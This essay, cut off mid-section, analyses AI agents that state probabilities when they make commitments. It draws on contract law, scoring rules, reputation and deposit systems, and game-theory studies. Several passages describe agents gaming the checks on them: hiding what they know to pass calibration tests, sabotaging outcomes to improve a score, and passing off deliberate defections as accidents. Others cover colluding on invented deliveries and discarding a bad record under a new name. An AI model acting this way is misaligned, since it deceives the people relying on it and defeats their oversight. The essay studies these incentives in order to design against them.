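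Goetz and Scott support expectation damages in ordinary bargains for much the same reason as Fuller and Perdue. Someone who accepts one promise often turns down another nearly as good, so the reliance loss is close to the full value of the promise.

They also describe how promisors respond to liability. Some make fewer promises, and others qualify their promises by adding conditions or admitting risks. Saying "80%" is one such qualification. A qualification makes the promise less valuable to the recipient but helps the recipient decide how much to rely on it. Without a penalty, a promisor may not bother to warn the recipient. Guilt, other people's anger and lost business can replace legal penalties, but perhaps not for an AI agent with no lasting reputation to lose.

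Goetz and Scott would also deny damages to a recipient who should have known that it was cheaper to protect itself. Under this rule, if the supplier says "60%" and the buyer clears its line anyway, the buyer bears the loss. The rule removes the temptation to rely too heavily on the commitment, but only if the supplier has told the buyer the odds.

### What a promise implies about the odds

An unconditional promise may imply a claim about probability. American courts already take a promise to imply that the promisor intends to keep it, and someone who promises without that intention can be liable for promissory fraud. Breaking the promise does not prove that the intention was missing. Daily Journal's *The promise is the lie*, a guide for litigators, warns that a claim needs facts suggesting that the promisor intended not to perform when making the promise.

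Ayres and Klass (2006), in *New Rules for Promissory Fraud*, argue that intentions matter to recipients only as evidence of the chance of performance. They propose that courts read an ordinary promise as a claim that performance is at least 50% likely, unless the context suggests another figure. The claim is true or false when the promisor makes it. A supplier that promises delivery when its chance of delivering is 30% has misstated the odds, even if it sincerely intends to deliver. If the chance was 90%, the claim was true even if a storm later closes the road and prevents delivery.

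A floor of 50% does not protect our buyer, which loses out whenever it relies on a promise made at 0.6. Ayres and Klass add a second default that would help, under which a promise also implies that the promisor does not believe the odds are too low for the recipient to rely on, unless the promisor gives a warning or states the probability. A supplier would violate this default by promising outright when it knows that its chance of keeping the promise is 0.6 and that the buyer needs 0.7, but not when it knows nothing about the buyer's alternatives. If the supplier's agent adds "You can count on us", the supplier guarantees that the odds are high enough for the buyer to rely on, whatever it knows.

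Stating a number replaces these implied claims. Under their proposal, a promisor who says "There is a seventy-five-percent chance I will perform" makes no claim about intention. This fits awkwardly with ordinary promising, where people care whether the other person means it. Even if the "75%" is accurate, the buyer cannot tell from it whether the supplier might lend out its truck.

A party can even mislead without breaking its promise. Ayres and Klass (2004), in *Promissory Fraud Without Breach*, imagine that Leona agrees either to buy Donald's land within a year for $100,000 or to pay him $5,000. She has already decided not to buy and only wants to keep the land from a rival. She pays the $5,000 as agreed, but Donald set that fee believing he had a fair chance of a sale. Ayres and Klass think he should be able to recover his losses. Sandholm and Lesser's contracts, which let either side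 withdraw by paying a set amount, are open to the same abuse by an agent that plans from the start to pay and withdraw.

### Breaking an "80%" commitment

A supplier that commits to an 80% chance of delivering parts breaks that commitment if it lets the chance fall below 80%, whether or not the parts arrive. The buyer's loss is then hard to measure.

Suppose the supplier lends out its truck, and the chance that the parts arrive drops from 0.8 to 0.5. If the parts arrive anyway, the buyer has lost nothing. If they don't, they might not have arrived even if the supplier had kept the truck. Assume that keeping the truck could only have helped. Then out of 100 such orders, 50 fail, and 20 of those would have failed anyway. The supplier's breach therefore caused 30 of the 50 failures, or 60%.

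Courts usually ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the loss. Since 60% passes that test, the buyer would recover the full 100 for each failure, including those the breach did not cause. If the supplier had let the chance fall only to 0.65, the breach would have caused 15 of the 35 failures, or 43%, and the buyer would recover nothing. A supplier could therefore breach by this much every week without paying damages.

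In *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), the English Court of Appeal instead allowed damages for a lost chance. An actor-manager had run a contest that offered stage engagements to 12 of 50 finalists, and his breach caused one finalist to miss her interview. Nobody could say whether she would have won, but the court upheld her award of £100. Under this approach, the supplier would pay 60% of the buyer's loss after each failure in the first case and 43% in the second.

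| Chance of delivery after the breach | Average harm per order | Average paid under the more-likely-than-not test | Average paid for the lost chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.65 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Paying for the lost chance matches the harm in both cases, so it is the natural remedy for a broken probabilistic commitment. But courts do not always award it. In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient for the reduced chance of recovery that followed a doctor's mistake. The buyer would also have to prove what the chance was before and after the supplier lent out its truck, and the supplier probably holds most of the evidence. A contract could avoid this dispute by setting a fixed charge for lending out the truck.

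### When software binds its principal

The supplier pays under any of these rules only if it is liable for what its agent said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered that question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that customers could apply for a bereavement discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. A page the chatbot linked to said the discount was not available after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

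The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and did not treat the chatbot's answer as a contractual promise. Negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss.

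The tribunal stated a reliance measure of damages for misrepresentation, which is supposed to put the victim where they would have been without the false statement. Without it, Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. But the tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between the full and discounted fares. Moffatt would have saved that amount had the chatbot been right, so the award equals what expectation damages would have given.

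Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the ruling an incremental step because earlier law dealt with tools that their owners programmed in advance. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautions that it is a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. At least it is clear that the airline could not blame its software.

Under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects such contracts, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

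Some statutes let senders disown an automated message if the system malfunctioned. Under one that ICT Policy Africa reproduces, the message counts as the sender's unless the sender proves that the system "did not properly execute such programming". This test suits a program with fixed rules, where a malfunction is easy to define. It is harder to apply when a language model invents a delivery date, because one could argue either that the model failed to follow its instructions or that it generated text as its developers built it to.

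The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template that countries can enact, addresses this problem. It comes from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law. A UNCITRAL working paper describes the concern that the output of AI systems may be hard to explain or to trace to the will of a particular party. Under the Model Law, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and an unexpected outcome is not enough by itself to change this. If the supplier's agent unexpectedly promises Friday delivery, the promise is still the supplier's. Other law determines the legal consequences, including what the supplier owes.

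California has barred a similar defence since January 2026. Under Assembly Bill 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Companies can also settle these matters in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a May 2026 working draft of standard terms for the European Law Institute, which had not yet approved it. Two companies whose agents trade often could write their own terms to define what "80%" commits the supplier to.

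### Whether a stated probability limits liability

A supplier whose agent honestly gives an 80% chance of on-time delivery has not promised it, so a single late delivery is not a breach. A buyer that needed 90% and relied on the estimate anyway would also struggle to show that its reliance was reasonable. Both points limit what the supplier may owe.

A stated probability can itself be false. If Air Canada's chatbot had said that a late application would "probably" succeed, the hedge would have done little to protect the airline, because its policy was to refuse such applications. How much a false probability costs the supplier depends on whether it changed the buyer's decision. Suppose the agent says 80%, the true figure is 60%, and the parts do not arrive. The buyer would have taken its backup if it had known the true figure, so the misstatement cost it 70. If the true figure was 75%, the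 buyer would have made the same decision anyway, so the error caused it no loss.

The agent's honesty affects the remedy. Courts have tended to assume that promisors know their own intentions and that any false promise is therefore deliberate. Ayres and Klass point out that an agent can be mistaken about what its principal intends, and anyone can be mistaken about the odds. For careless mistakes, they propose compensation for reliance costs and the cost of the lawsuit, and they reserve punitive damages for fraud. A supplier's agent that quotes an out-of-date stock figure would fall under the milder rule, unless the supplier knew the figure was wrong or did not care whether it was.

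The main weakness of a stated probability is that it is hard to prove false, since one missed delivery is very little evidence against "80%". Ayres and Klass would let buyers use the promisor's past record as evidence. But a buyer who places only one order may never see that record, so many false probabilities would go unpunished.

To make up for this, they suggest that where such misstatements are especially likely to escape detection, courts could divide the damages by the chance of enforcement. If one in four misled buyers could prove its case, a loss of 70 would lead to an award of 280. They would also let the parties agree that nobody is liable for honest or careless errors about probability. A supplier might well put such a clause in its standard terms, and its agent could then quote probabilities carelessly without making the supplier liable.

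## Checking stated probabilities and rewarding honest ones

Suppose the supplier's agent says that delivery is 80% likely, the parts do not arrive, and the buyer suspects that the true figure was 60%. A missed delivery is twice as likely at 60% as at 80%, so if the buyer had thought the two figures equally plausible, it should now favour 60% by two to one. But two successful deliveries would almost cancel that evidence, so the buyer needs a longer record before it can accuse the agent of overstating the probability.

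### How long the record has to be

A common statistical standard allows a 5% risk of accusing an honest agent and asks for an 80% chance of catching one that overstates. To tell a true rate of 80% from one of 60%, the usual formula gives

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 29 deliveries,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The buyer would reject "80%" if 19 or fewer of the 29 deliveries arrived. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation shows that this test catches a 60% supplier only 78.5% of the time. Reaching 80% takes 35 deliveries, with rejection at 23 or fewer.

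With weekly orders, 29 deliveries take more than six months. A buyer that prepares every week because of a false "80%" averages 10 less per week than it would with its backup, so it is 290 worse off by the time it has enough evidence to detect the overstatement. Smaller overstatements take much longer to detect. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, note that the number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the overstatement. By the formula above, telling 80% from 70% takes about 109 deliveries.

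These figures also assume that deliveries succeed or fail independently. If one storm stops ten trucks, the buyer learns little more from the ten failures than from one. A supplier with hundreds of customers may make 29 deliveries in a morning, but somebody has to pool the results, and those deliveries share the same weather.

### Why calibration is not enough

Most agents will state different probabilities for different orders. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists check such forecasts. They sort the forecasts into ten bands, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, work out how often the event happened in each band, and plot that frequency against the middle of the band. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. If only 65% of the deliveries in the 80–90% band arrive, the point for that band falls well below the diagonal.

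The Brier score summarises the record in a single number. It is the average of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the parts arrive and 0 if they don't. Lower scores are better. The score splits into two parts, as Foster and Hart (2022) explain in *Calibeating*. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often deliveries given that probability arrive. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among deliveries given the same probability.

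The table covers the supplier whose chance of delivery is 0.9 in half the weeks and 0.6 in the other half. It shows the long-run scores for four ways its agent could talk, and the average result for a buyer that believes the agent.

| What the agent says | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score | Buyer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in good weeks, 60% in bad ones | 0 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 40 |
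| 75% every week | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 35 |
| 100% in good weeks, 50% in bad ones | 0.01 | 0.165 | 0.175 | 40 |
| 100% every week | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 35 |

The agent that always says 75% is perfectly calibrated, but the buyer learns nothing from it about the coming week. Although the agent that says 100% or 50% is miscalibrated, its forecasts distinguish good weeks from bad ones, and the buyer does as well as they would with a fully honest agent.

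The buyer can even correct such an agent's forecasts. Foster and Hart show that replacing each forecast with the frequency observed on earlier occasions when the agent gave the same figure lowers the Brier score, in the long run, by the full calibration score. Once the buyer has seen that "100%" means 90% and "50%" means 60%, it can adjust the agent's forecasts accordingly. If an agent says "75%" every week, no adjustment can show the buyer how the chances differ from week to week.

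An agent can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about deliveries. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who may randomise can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever sequence of events occurs. A forecaster who doesn't randomise can fail badly, because an opponent who hears each forecast could deliver whenever the stated probability is below 50% and withhold delivery otherwise.

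In one simple method, the agent chooses its probabilities using only its record of past forecasts and deliveries, without needing to check the road. If deliveries given a 70% chance have arrived more than 70% of the time, and those given 80% have arrived less than 80% of the time, the agent picks between the two figures at random. It weights the choice so that its errors tend to cancel whatever happens next.

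Calibration tests can also reward an agent for hiding what it knows. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that applies to deliveries. Orders come in threes: a toss-up, one the agent knows will fail and one it knows will arrive. An honest agent says 50%, 0% and 100%, but if 54 of 100 toss-ups happen to arrive, it looks slightly miscalibrated. A strategic agent also says 50% for the toss-up, then waits for the result. If the toss-up arrives, the agent says 50% for the delivery it knows will fail, and if the toss-up fails, it says 50% for the one it knows will arrive. Exactly half of its "50%" deliveries then arrive, so it looks perfectly calibrated.

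The Brier score penalises this trick, adding 0.25 for every group of three. Haghtalab and colleagues also propose measuring calibration on a random subset of the forecasts, so that the agent can't tell which lucky results to cancel. That makes honesty nearly optimal. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure (2025)* develops a measure that makes honesty exactly optimal when the agent submits its forecasts as a batch.

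### Why a promisor differs from a weather forecaster

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent gets the best expected score by stating its true probability. If the true probability is *q* and the agent states *p*, its average penalty is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

A weather forecaster can't change *q*, so it can only make the second term zero by being honest. A supplier can also shrink the first term, most easily by making sure the delivery fails. An agent that states 0% and doesn't load the truck gets a perfect score of 0, while one that works hard and honestly reports 80% averages 0.16.

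*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions (2025)* points out that most research on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the event, and traces an explicit statement of a similar assumption to 1956. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a company that rewards staff for predicting whether a product will ship on time may give some who can affect the release a reason to sabotage it.

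Rewards for accuracy can distort conduct in milder ways too. In *Predicting Own Action*, Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) study workers who state the probability that they will take a photograph tomorrow by day or by night. They prove that only a strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that workers who choose the best declaration for themselves will then act as declared. In their example, a worker has declared an 80% chance of going by day. When it is cloudy, she has no preference between day and night, but she earns 4.85 for going by day and 1.21 for going by night, so she always goes by day. Such payments sometimes lead workers to choose a time that suits them less, and Oka and colleagues show that no rule that keeps declarations accurate can avoid this.

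### A payment that also rewards delivery

Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, looked for rules that reward both accuracy and effort in software teams, where a worker who helps to predict a completion date can also work slowly. One of their formulas adapts easily to the supplier. If the agent states probability *p*, the buyer pays it 200*p* − 100*p*² when the parts arrive and charges it 100*p*² when they don't. At a true probability *q*, the supplier's average payment is

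*q*(200*p* − 100*p*²) − (1 − *q*)100*p*² = 200*pq* − 100*p*² = 100*q*² − 100(*p* − *q*)².

The last term is zero when *p* equals *q* and lowers the payment otherwise, so the agent does best by being honest. An honest agent earns 100*q*² on average, which rises with the chance of delivery.

| True and stated probability | Payment on delivery | Charge on failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
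| 0.6 | 84 | 36 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 81 | 81 |

An agent that states 0% and does nothing now earns nothing. An agent that says 80% when the true chance is 60% earns 32 on average, instead of the 36 it would earn by saying 60%. The payment also gives the supplier a reason to keep its truck on the job. Once its agent has said 80%, the supplier earns 160 more if the parts arrive than if they don't. Lending out the truck and letting the chance fall from 80% to 50% would cost it 48 on average.

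The scale of 100 may be too generous, however. In the earlier example, keeping the truck free raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.8 at a cost of 8, and a standby driver raised it to 0.9 for another 12. At a scale of 100, the driver brings the supplier an extra 17, so the supplier hires one, although the improvement is worth only 10 to the buyer. At a scale of 50, the truck brings an extra 14 and the driver 8.5, so the supplier keeps the truck free but does not hire the driver, which gives the best total.

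The buyer would still pay an average of 32 for a delivery worth only 10 more than its backup. It can recover the difference by charging the supplier a fixed fee to take part. If the fee is between 22 and 24, neither side loses, and the fee does not affect the probability the agent should state.

Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, also make payment depend on the outcome, to choose among several agents. In their example, a job is worth 210. One agent would certainly succeed at a cost of 100, so the buyer could make 110 by hiring it. A second agent costs 60 and succeeds nine times in ten, so hiring it is better on average. The second agent receives 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails, so its average profit is 19. Under this payment rule, it gains nothing by exaggerating its chance of success. A single buyer that knows its own threshold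 could use the guarantee from the previous section instead. A stated probability is more useful when many buyers with different backups will rely on the same delivery.

### Where the payment rule fails

A cautious supplier will understate its chance of success. If the true probability is 0.8 and its agent says 70%, the charge for failure falls from 64 to 49, while the average payment falls only from 64 to 63. The supplier gives up little to limit its loss, but the stated figure drops to the buyer's threshold. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* describes ways to adjust a scoring rule for a forecaster's attitude to risk, but the buyer would have to know that attitude. The problem is smaller for a company with many small orders, because its good and bad luck largely even out.

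An agent that gains from being relied on will overstate its probability. Suppose the supplier earns an extra 4 whenever the buyer prepares, perhaps by selling it rush handling, and that the payment rule applies whichever plan the buyer chooses. An agent whose true probability is 60% would claim 70% to get the buyer to prepare, because the false claim costs it only 100 × 0.1² = 1 and earns it 4.

Lovén and Tarkoma show that the buyer can correct for this by requiring a higher stated probability before it prepares. A supplier at exactly 0.7 loses 100 × 0.2² = 4 by claiming 90%, so if the buyer prepares only when the claim is 90% or more, suppliers below 0.7 have no reason to exaggerate. Those between 0.7 and 0.9 will all claim 90%, so the buyer always makes the right choice, but the claim no longer shows how likely delivery is. If being relied on were worth more than 9, some suppliers below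 0.7 would gain even by claiming 100%, and no threshold would separate them from suppliers above 0.7.

The rule also works only if agents can pay when they fail. If the buyer dropped the charge for failure, every agent would claim 100%. Porter and colleagues note the same problem when agents compete for a task and never have to pay for failing. The buyer could instead add 100 to every payment so that none was negative, but then an agent could collect 100 by stating 0% and doing nothing. An agent with no money of its own therefore needs a deposit from its principal or a backer. *Quantifying Trust (2026)* applies established financial arrangements to AI agents, including collateral and underwriters who accept the risk of failure for a premium. The buyer could also use the premium as a second estimate of the odds, made by someone with money at stake.

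Once the agent has said 80%, the buyer gains 160 by denying that the parts arrived, and the supplier gains as much by pretending that they did, so neither should decide alone whether they arrived. *Beyond Self-Resolution (2026)* proposes tying an agent's payment to evidence from outside its own report, such as logs, hidden tests or later audits. A port's gate record would be enough to check the supplier's delivery. Judging whether software or advice is good enough to count as delivered is harder.

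Two parties may also cheat together. Bacon and colleagues describe a manager who scores well by predicting the right date and a worker who scores well when the predicted date is late. The two can agree on a late date, and the worker can then slow down to meet it. To prevent this, Bacon and colleagues require that the worker's score and the pair's combined score both reward accuracy and never rise when the work is slower. Their proof does not cover invented jobs. If a marketplace funded the supplier's payments, a supplier and a friendly buyer could report an imaginary delivery with a stated probability of "100%" and share the payment of 100.

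### What a software agent's record is a record of

An AI agent with a long record of punctual deliveries may not be the same agent next week, whereas a human driver would still be the same person. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) describes agents as bundles of a base model, the software around it, the environment it runs in and whatever information its operator provides. Changing any of these can change how often the agent delivers. If the supplier updates its model every three months, a buyer with weekly orders sees about 13 deliveries from each version and never reaches 29.

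Copying has the opposite effect, because results from one copy are evidence about the others. A thousand copies could build a useful record in an hour. But the evidence carries over only where the rest of the bundle is similar, and a copy working for a company with older trucks will miss more deliveries. *The Agent Economy (2026)* likewise argues that reputation should be specific to a type of task, since an agent good at reviewing code may be poor at creative writing. For deliveries, it probably makes most sense to keep the record under the company's name, marked with the agent's version, because the company owns the trucks and is harder to rename than the agent.

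An agent with no identifiable company behind it can abandon a bad record and start again. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when cheating and restarting is profitable. Suppose an agent handles orders worth 1,000 for a 10% fee, could steal half the money, and would spend 50 on setting up under a new name. Cheating would bring it 450 now, while honest work would bring 100. Honest work also preserves its future orders, which may be worth far more, but only if a new name would take a long time to attract business. A good record gives the agent more to lose by cheating, but it also makes cheating more tempting because customers entrust the agent with more money.

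If the agent posts a deposit and forfeits 30% of the value of its orders when it cheats, its gain from cheating falls to 150. If it forfeits more than 35%, honest work pays better even for an agent that cares only about the present, leaving aside its costs. But deposits tie up money. Gatta and colleagues point out that this makes honest work less profitable and can reduce the effort an agent puts into quality.

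*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy (2026)* suggests that agents could stake computing time instead of money. *The Agent Economy* proposes that agents without assets stake their reputations, so that a default damages their standing. This would deter an agent only if a new reputation were hard to build.

### Registries and deposits in practice

At present, an operator can sometimes get a reputation for an AI agent very easily. ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains, went live on Ethereum in January 2026. It gives each agent an identity and lets customers post feedback about it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains up to mid-May. Few led to a working agent. Owners can also transfer an identity, so a buyer may be looking at a record that a different operator earned.

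| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once fakes are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one piece of feedback | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Inventing 29 successes would cost about $1.60 at the Ethereum price. The registry also rarely ties feedback to a transaction that anyone can verify. Its scores do not share a common scale, so a buyer could not use them to test a stated "80%" even if every reviewer were honest.

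*AgentValve (2026)* tries to limit the damage from fake identities instead of detecting each one. It caps how much payment can flow to a group of agents according to how much trust honest agents outside the group have extended to it. Members can't raise the cap by creating more identities or vouching for one another.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for companies to back specific promises with money. A company registers a rule that its agent will follow, such as emailing only people on an approved list, and deposits money in a blockchain program. The agent's software logs its actions and records digital fingerprints of the log, so later changes can be detected. A user who suspects a violation posts a bond and files a claim. The company then has three days to give the log to an independent verifier. If it doesn't,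 or if the log has been altered, the user wins the claim. If the claim fails, the user loses the bond.

In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. The rate rose to 79.8% when the agents recorded permissions and other key information in a structured form, with false alarms in about 7% of cases. The method covers only rules that a program can check from the log, and it depends on the company having installed the logging software properly.

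The supplier could use this system to promise that its agent won't reassign the truck before Friday. The buyer would then have evidence about the supplier's conduct that a delivery record alone can't provide, and would receive compensation if the agent reassigned the truck anyway. The amount would depend on how much the supplier had set aside. In Hua and colleagues' example, the company deposits 1 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and owes 0.1 ETH for each proven violation. The deposit covers ten claims, so an eleventh user would have to wait until the company added more.

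## Commitments among several parties with different interests

Some projects succeed only if several parties all deliver. Suppose such a project is worth 10 to each party if they all deliver and nothing otherwise, while working alone is worth a guaranteed 6. A party that is sure it will deliver should join if the chance that all the others deliver is above 0.6.

### How individual percentages combine

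If four partners each deliver independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all four deliver is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The project is worth 6.6 on average, so joining beats working alone. Adding a fifth partner lowers the probability to 0.59 and the average to 5.9, so the member should stay out, even though each partner is as reliable as before. For joining to be worthwhile, ten partners would each need a probability of about 0.95, and twenty would need about 0.975. Small improvements matter near this threshold. If an outright promise made each of five partners try a little harder, raising their individual probabilities from 0.90 to 0.91, the joint chance would be 0.62 and the project would be worth joining.

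But partners often fail for the same reason. Five AI agents that run on the same model may misread the same instruction or stop working in the same outage. If they always fail together, the joint chance that all of them succeed stays at 0.9 however many there are, and the project is worth 9. If a shared fault stops all five in 5% of cases, and separate faults bring each agent's own chance down to 0.9, the joint chance is about 0.72. If no two of them ever fail at the same time, it is only 0.5. So when five agents each accurately state a 90% chance, the joint chance can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, a range that includes the member's threshold of 0.6.

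Shared failures help this project but do harm when partners are meant to be backups for each other. If a buyer orders the same parts from two suppliers, each with a 0.8 chance of delivering, and they fail independently, the chance of at least one delivery is 0.96. If both suppliers rely on the same carrier and fail only when it does, that chance stays at 0.8.

An agent can help by saying what its failures depend on, or by giving a conditional figure such as "90% overall, but 99% if the others deliver". It should also say whether its figure assumes that everyone joins. If six members each hear "90%" from the other five and calculate that joining is worth 5.9, they will all leave, and none of the 90% figures will hold.

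### When the doubt is about will

Unlike members of the joint project, players in a prisoner's dilemma can gain by letting each other down. *CoopEval* (2026), a study by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues of how language models behave in such games, uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating brings 2*p* on average and defecting brings 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + 2*p*. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so even an honest "95%" gives the listener no selfish reason to cooperate. When Tewolde and colleagues had six models play single rounds of four such games, the newer models nearly always defected. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

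A player who says "I will probably cooperate" can also disguise deliberate defections. Suppose two players meet every week, and one says "80%" and then deliberately defects one week in five. If its partner always cooperates, the defector averages 2.2 and the partner 1.6, whereas each would get 2 if both always cooperated. If both players defect this often, each averages 1.8. The defector is perfectly calibrated and can pass off each defection as one of the failures it warned about. If it had promised outright to cooperate, its first deliberate defection would have broken the promise.

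### The value of being bound

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argues that giving up one's freedom to choose can be an advantage if the other side can see it. For example, a buyer may want to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he only insists on that price, the seller can wait for him to give in. But if he has bet a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more, and the bet is enforceable, the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet must be hard to undo, because otherwise the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel it. The seller may also have already bound himself to $19,000, in which case they can't make a deal.

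Schelling notes that a bargaining agent can have the same effect if its instructions are visible and hard to change. This suits AI agents, since a company can publish an agent's spending limit and enforce it in software.

A stated probability is a weaker tool here than a binding commitment. Suppose the seller can accept $16,000 for his house or hold out for $19,000, and the house is worth $15,000 to him if the sale falls through. Holding out makes sense only if the chance that the buyer refuses is below 75%, so the buyer could get the lower price by convincing him that the chance is 80%. But the seller has little reason to believe that figure, because once he holds out, a buyer who isn't bound to refuse would rather pay $19,000 than lose a house he values at $20,000.

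Schelling points out that a company's "right" to be sued, which sounds like a burden, lets the company make promises that others will believe. A kidnapper who would like to free his victim may be unable to, because the victim has no way to bind himself to stay silent. When nobody can enforce a promise, the parties can sometimes divide it into small steps. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to charity if the other does can pay in instalments, so that neither risks more than one instalment. AI agents could trade in very small instalments with little overhead, though a single delivery due on Friday is hard to divide.

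Chance can make a threat more believable when the person making it can't control the outcome. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* describes Schelling's example of two climbers roped together beside a crevasse, one of whom wants the other to give way. A threat to jump is hard to believe, because jumping would kill them both. If the climber instead steps onto slippery ice near the edge, both are in danger, and the other may give way to end it. Schelling, who gives the idea a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), called this a "threat that leaves something to chance" and used it to explain how a nuclear threat could be credible.

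Saying "I will probably jump" would not work in the same way, because the climber would still have to decide to jump, whereas once on the ice, the climber doesn't decide whether to slip. Likewise, a supplier's "80%" is easier to trust when the other 20% depends on the weather than when it depends on the supplier's own choices.

### Failures that may be accidents

Partners often can't tell which of these they are facing. To study how people respond, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, anonymously and by computer. In each round, a player could pay 2 points to give the partner 3 to 8 points, depending on the version of the game. After each round, the game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing with the same partner.

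In the main versions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players knew this rate and learned when their own moves had been reversed, but they saw only the move their partner ended up making, not the one their partner intended. Other groups played with a lower error rate or no errors. The table covers the version in which cooperating gave the partner 8, and uses each player's last four games.

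| Moves that misfire | Cooperation in all rounds | Kept cooperating after a partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were much more patient when a defection might have been an accident, and many said afterwards that this was why. Their patience made sense, because when one move in eight misfires, a defection is seven times as likely from someone who meant to defect as from someone who meant to cooperate, and the reverse holds for a cooperative move. If a player starts out thinking that the partner is equally likely to be someone who always means to cooperate or someone who always means to defect, then after two cooperative moves and one defection the odds are still seven to one that the partner means to cooperate. A second defection makes the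 odds even.

One common strategy was to defect only after the partner had defected twice in a row. In this version, it earned more than any other strategy people used. Always defecting earned about 30% less, though roughly a quarter of players did it. But when cooperating gave the partner only 3, overall cooperation fell to 32% and always defecting earned the most. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a replication database, lists one successful replication of the study, from 2016.

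Players can also exploit a partner's patience. Fudenberg and colleagues report that some players cooperated at first and then defected, hoping that their partner would blame the computer. A player who deliberately defected one round in eight would appear to defect about 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% from accidents alone. The test that needed 29 deliveries to tell 80% from 60% would need about 91 rounds to detect this difference, but the games lasted about eight rounds.

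In the experiment, the researchers set the error rate and told everyone what it was. An agent that announces its own error rate has a reason to exaggerate it, because the agent can then pass off more deliberate defections as errors. Its partner would need other evidence of the rate, such as a log of the agent's intended moves.

### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

Wyse and colleagues tested whether enforceable contracts help language models cooperate, using a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a four-by-four grid of mostly red and blue squares, and each step uses up a chip of the matching colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can reach the goal without help. On another 20, each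 needs two chips from the other, and on the remaining 40 only one player needs help.

In the main version, players can't swap chips directly. They can only promise to pay for some of their partner's later steps, and they can refuse when the time comes. The researchers compared this with three kinds of contract that the players could negotiate before the game:

- A coded tile contract lists squares that one player will pay for. Software transfers the chip when the partner steps there, and a player who has no chip to give scores zero.
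- A natural-language tile contract covers the same sort of deal, but the conversation itself is the agreement. Another model reads it at each move and decides whether it applies.
- A points contract makes a player hand over up to 20 points on reaching the goal.

Six models each played against a copy of themselves: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, and two sizes of Qwen 3.

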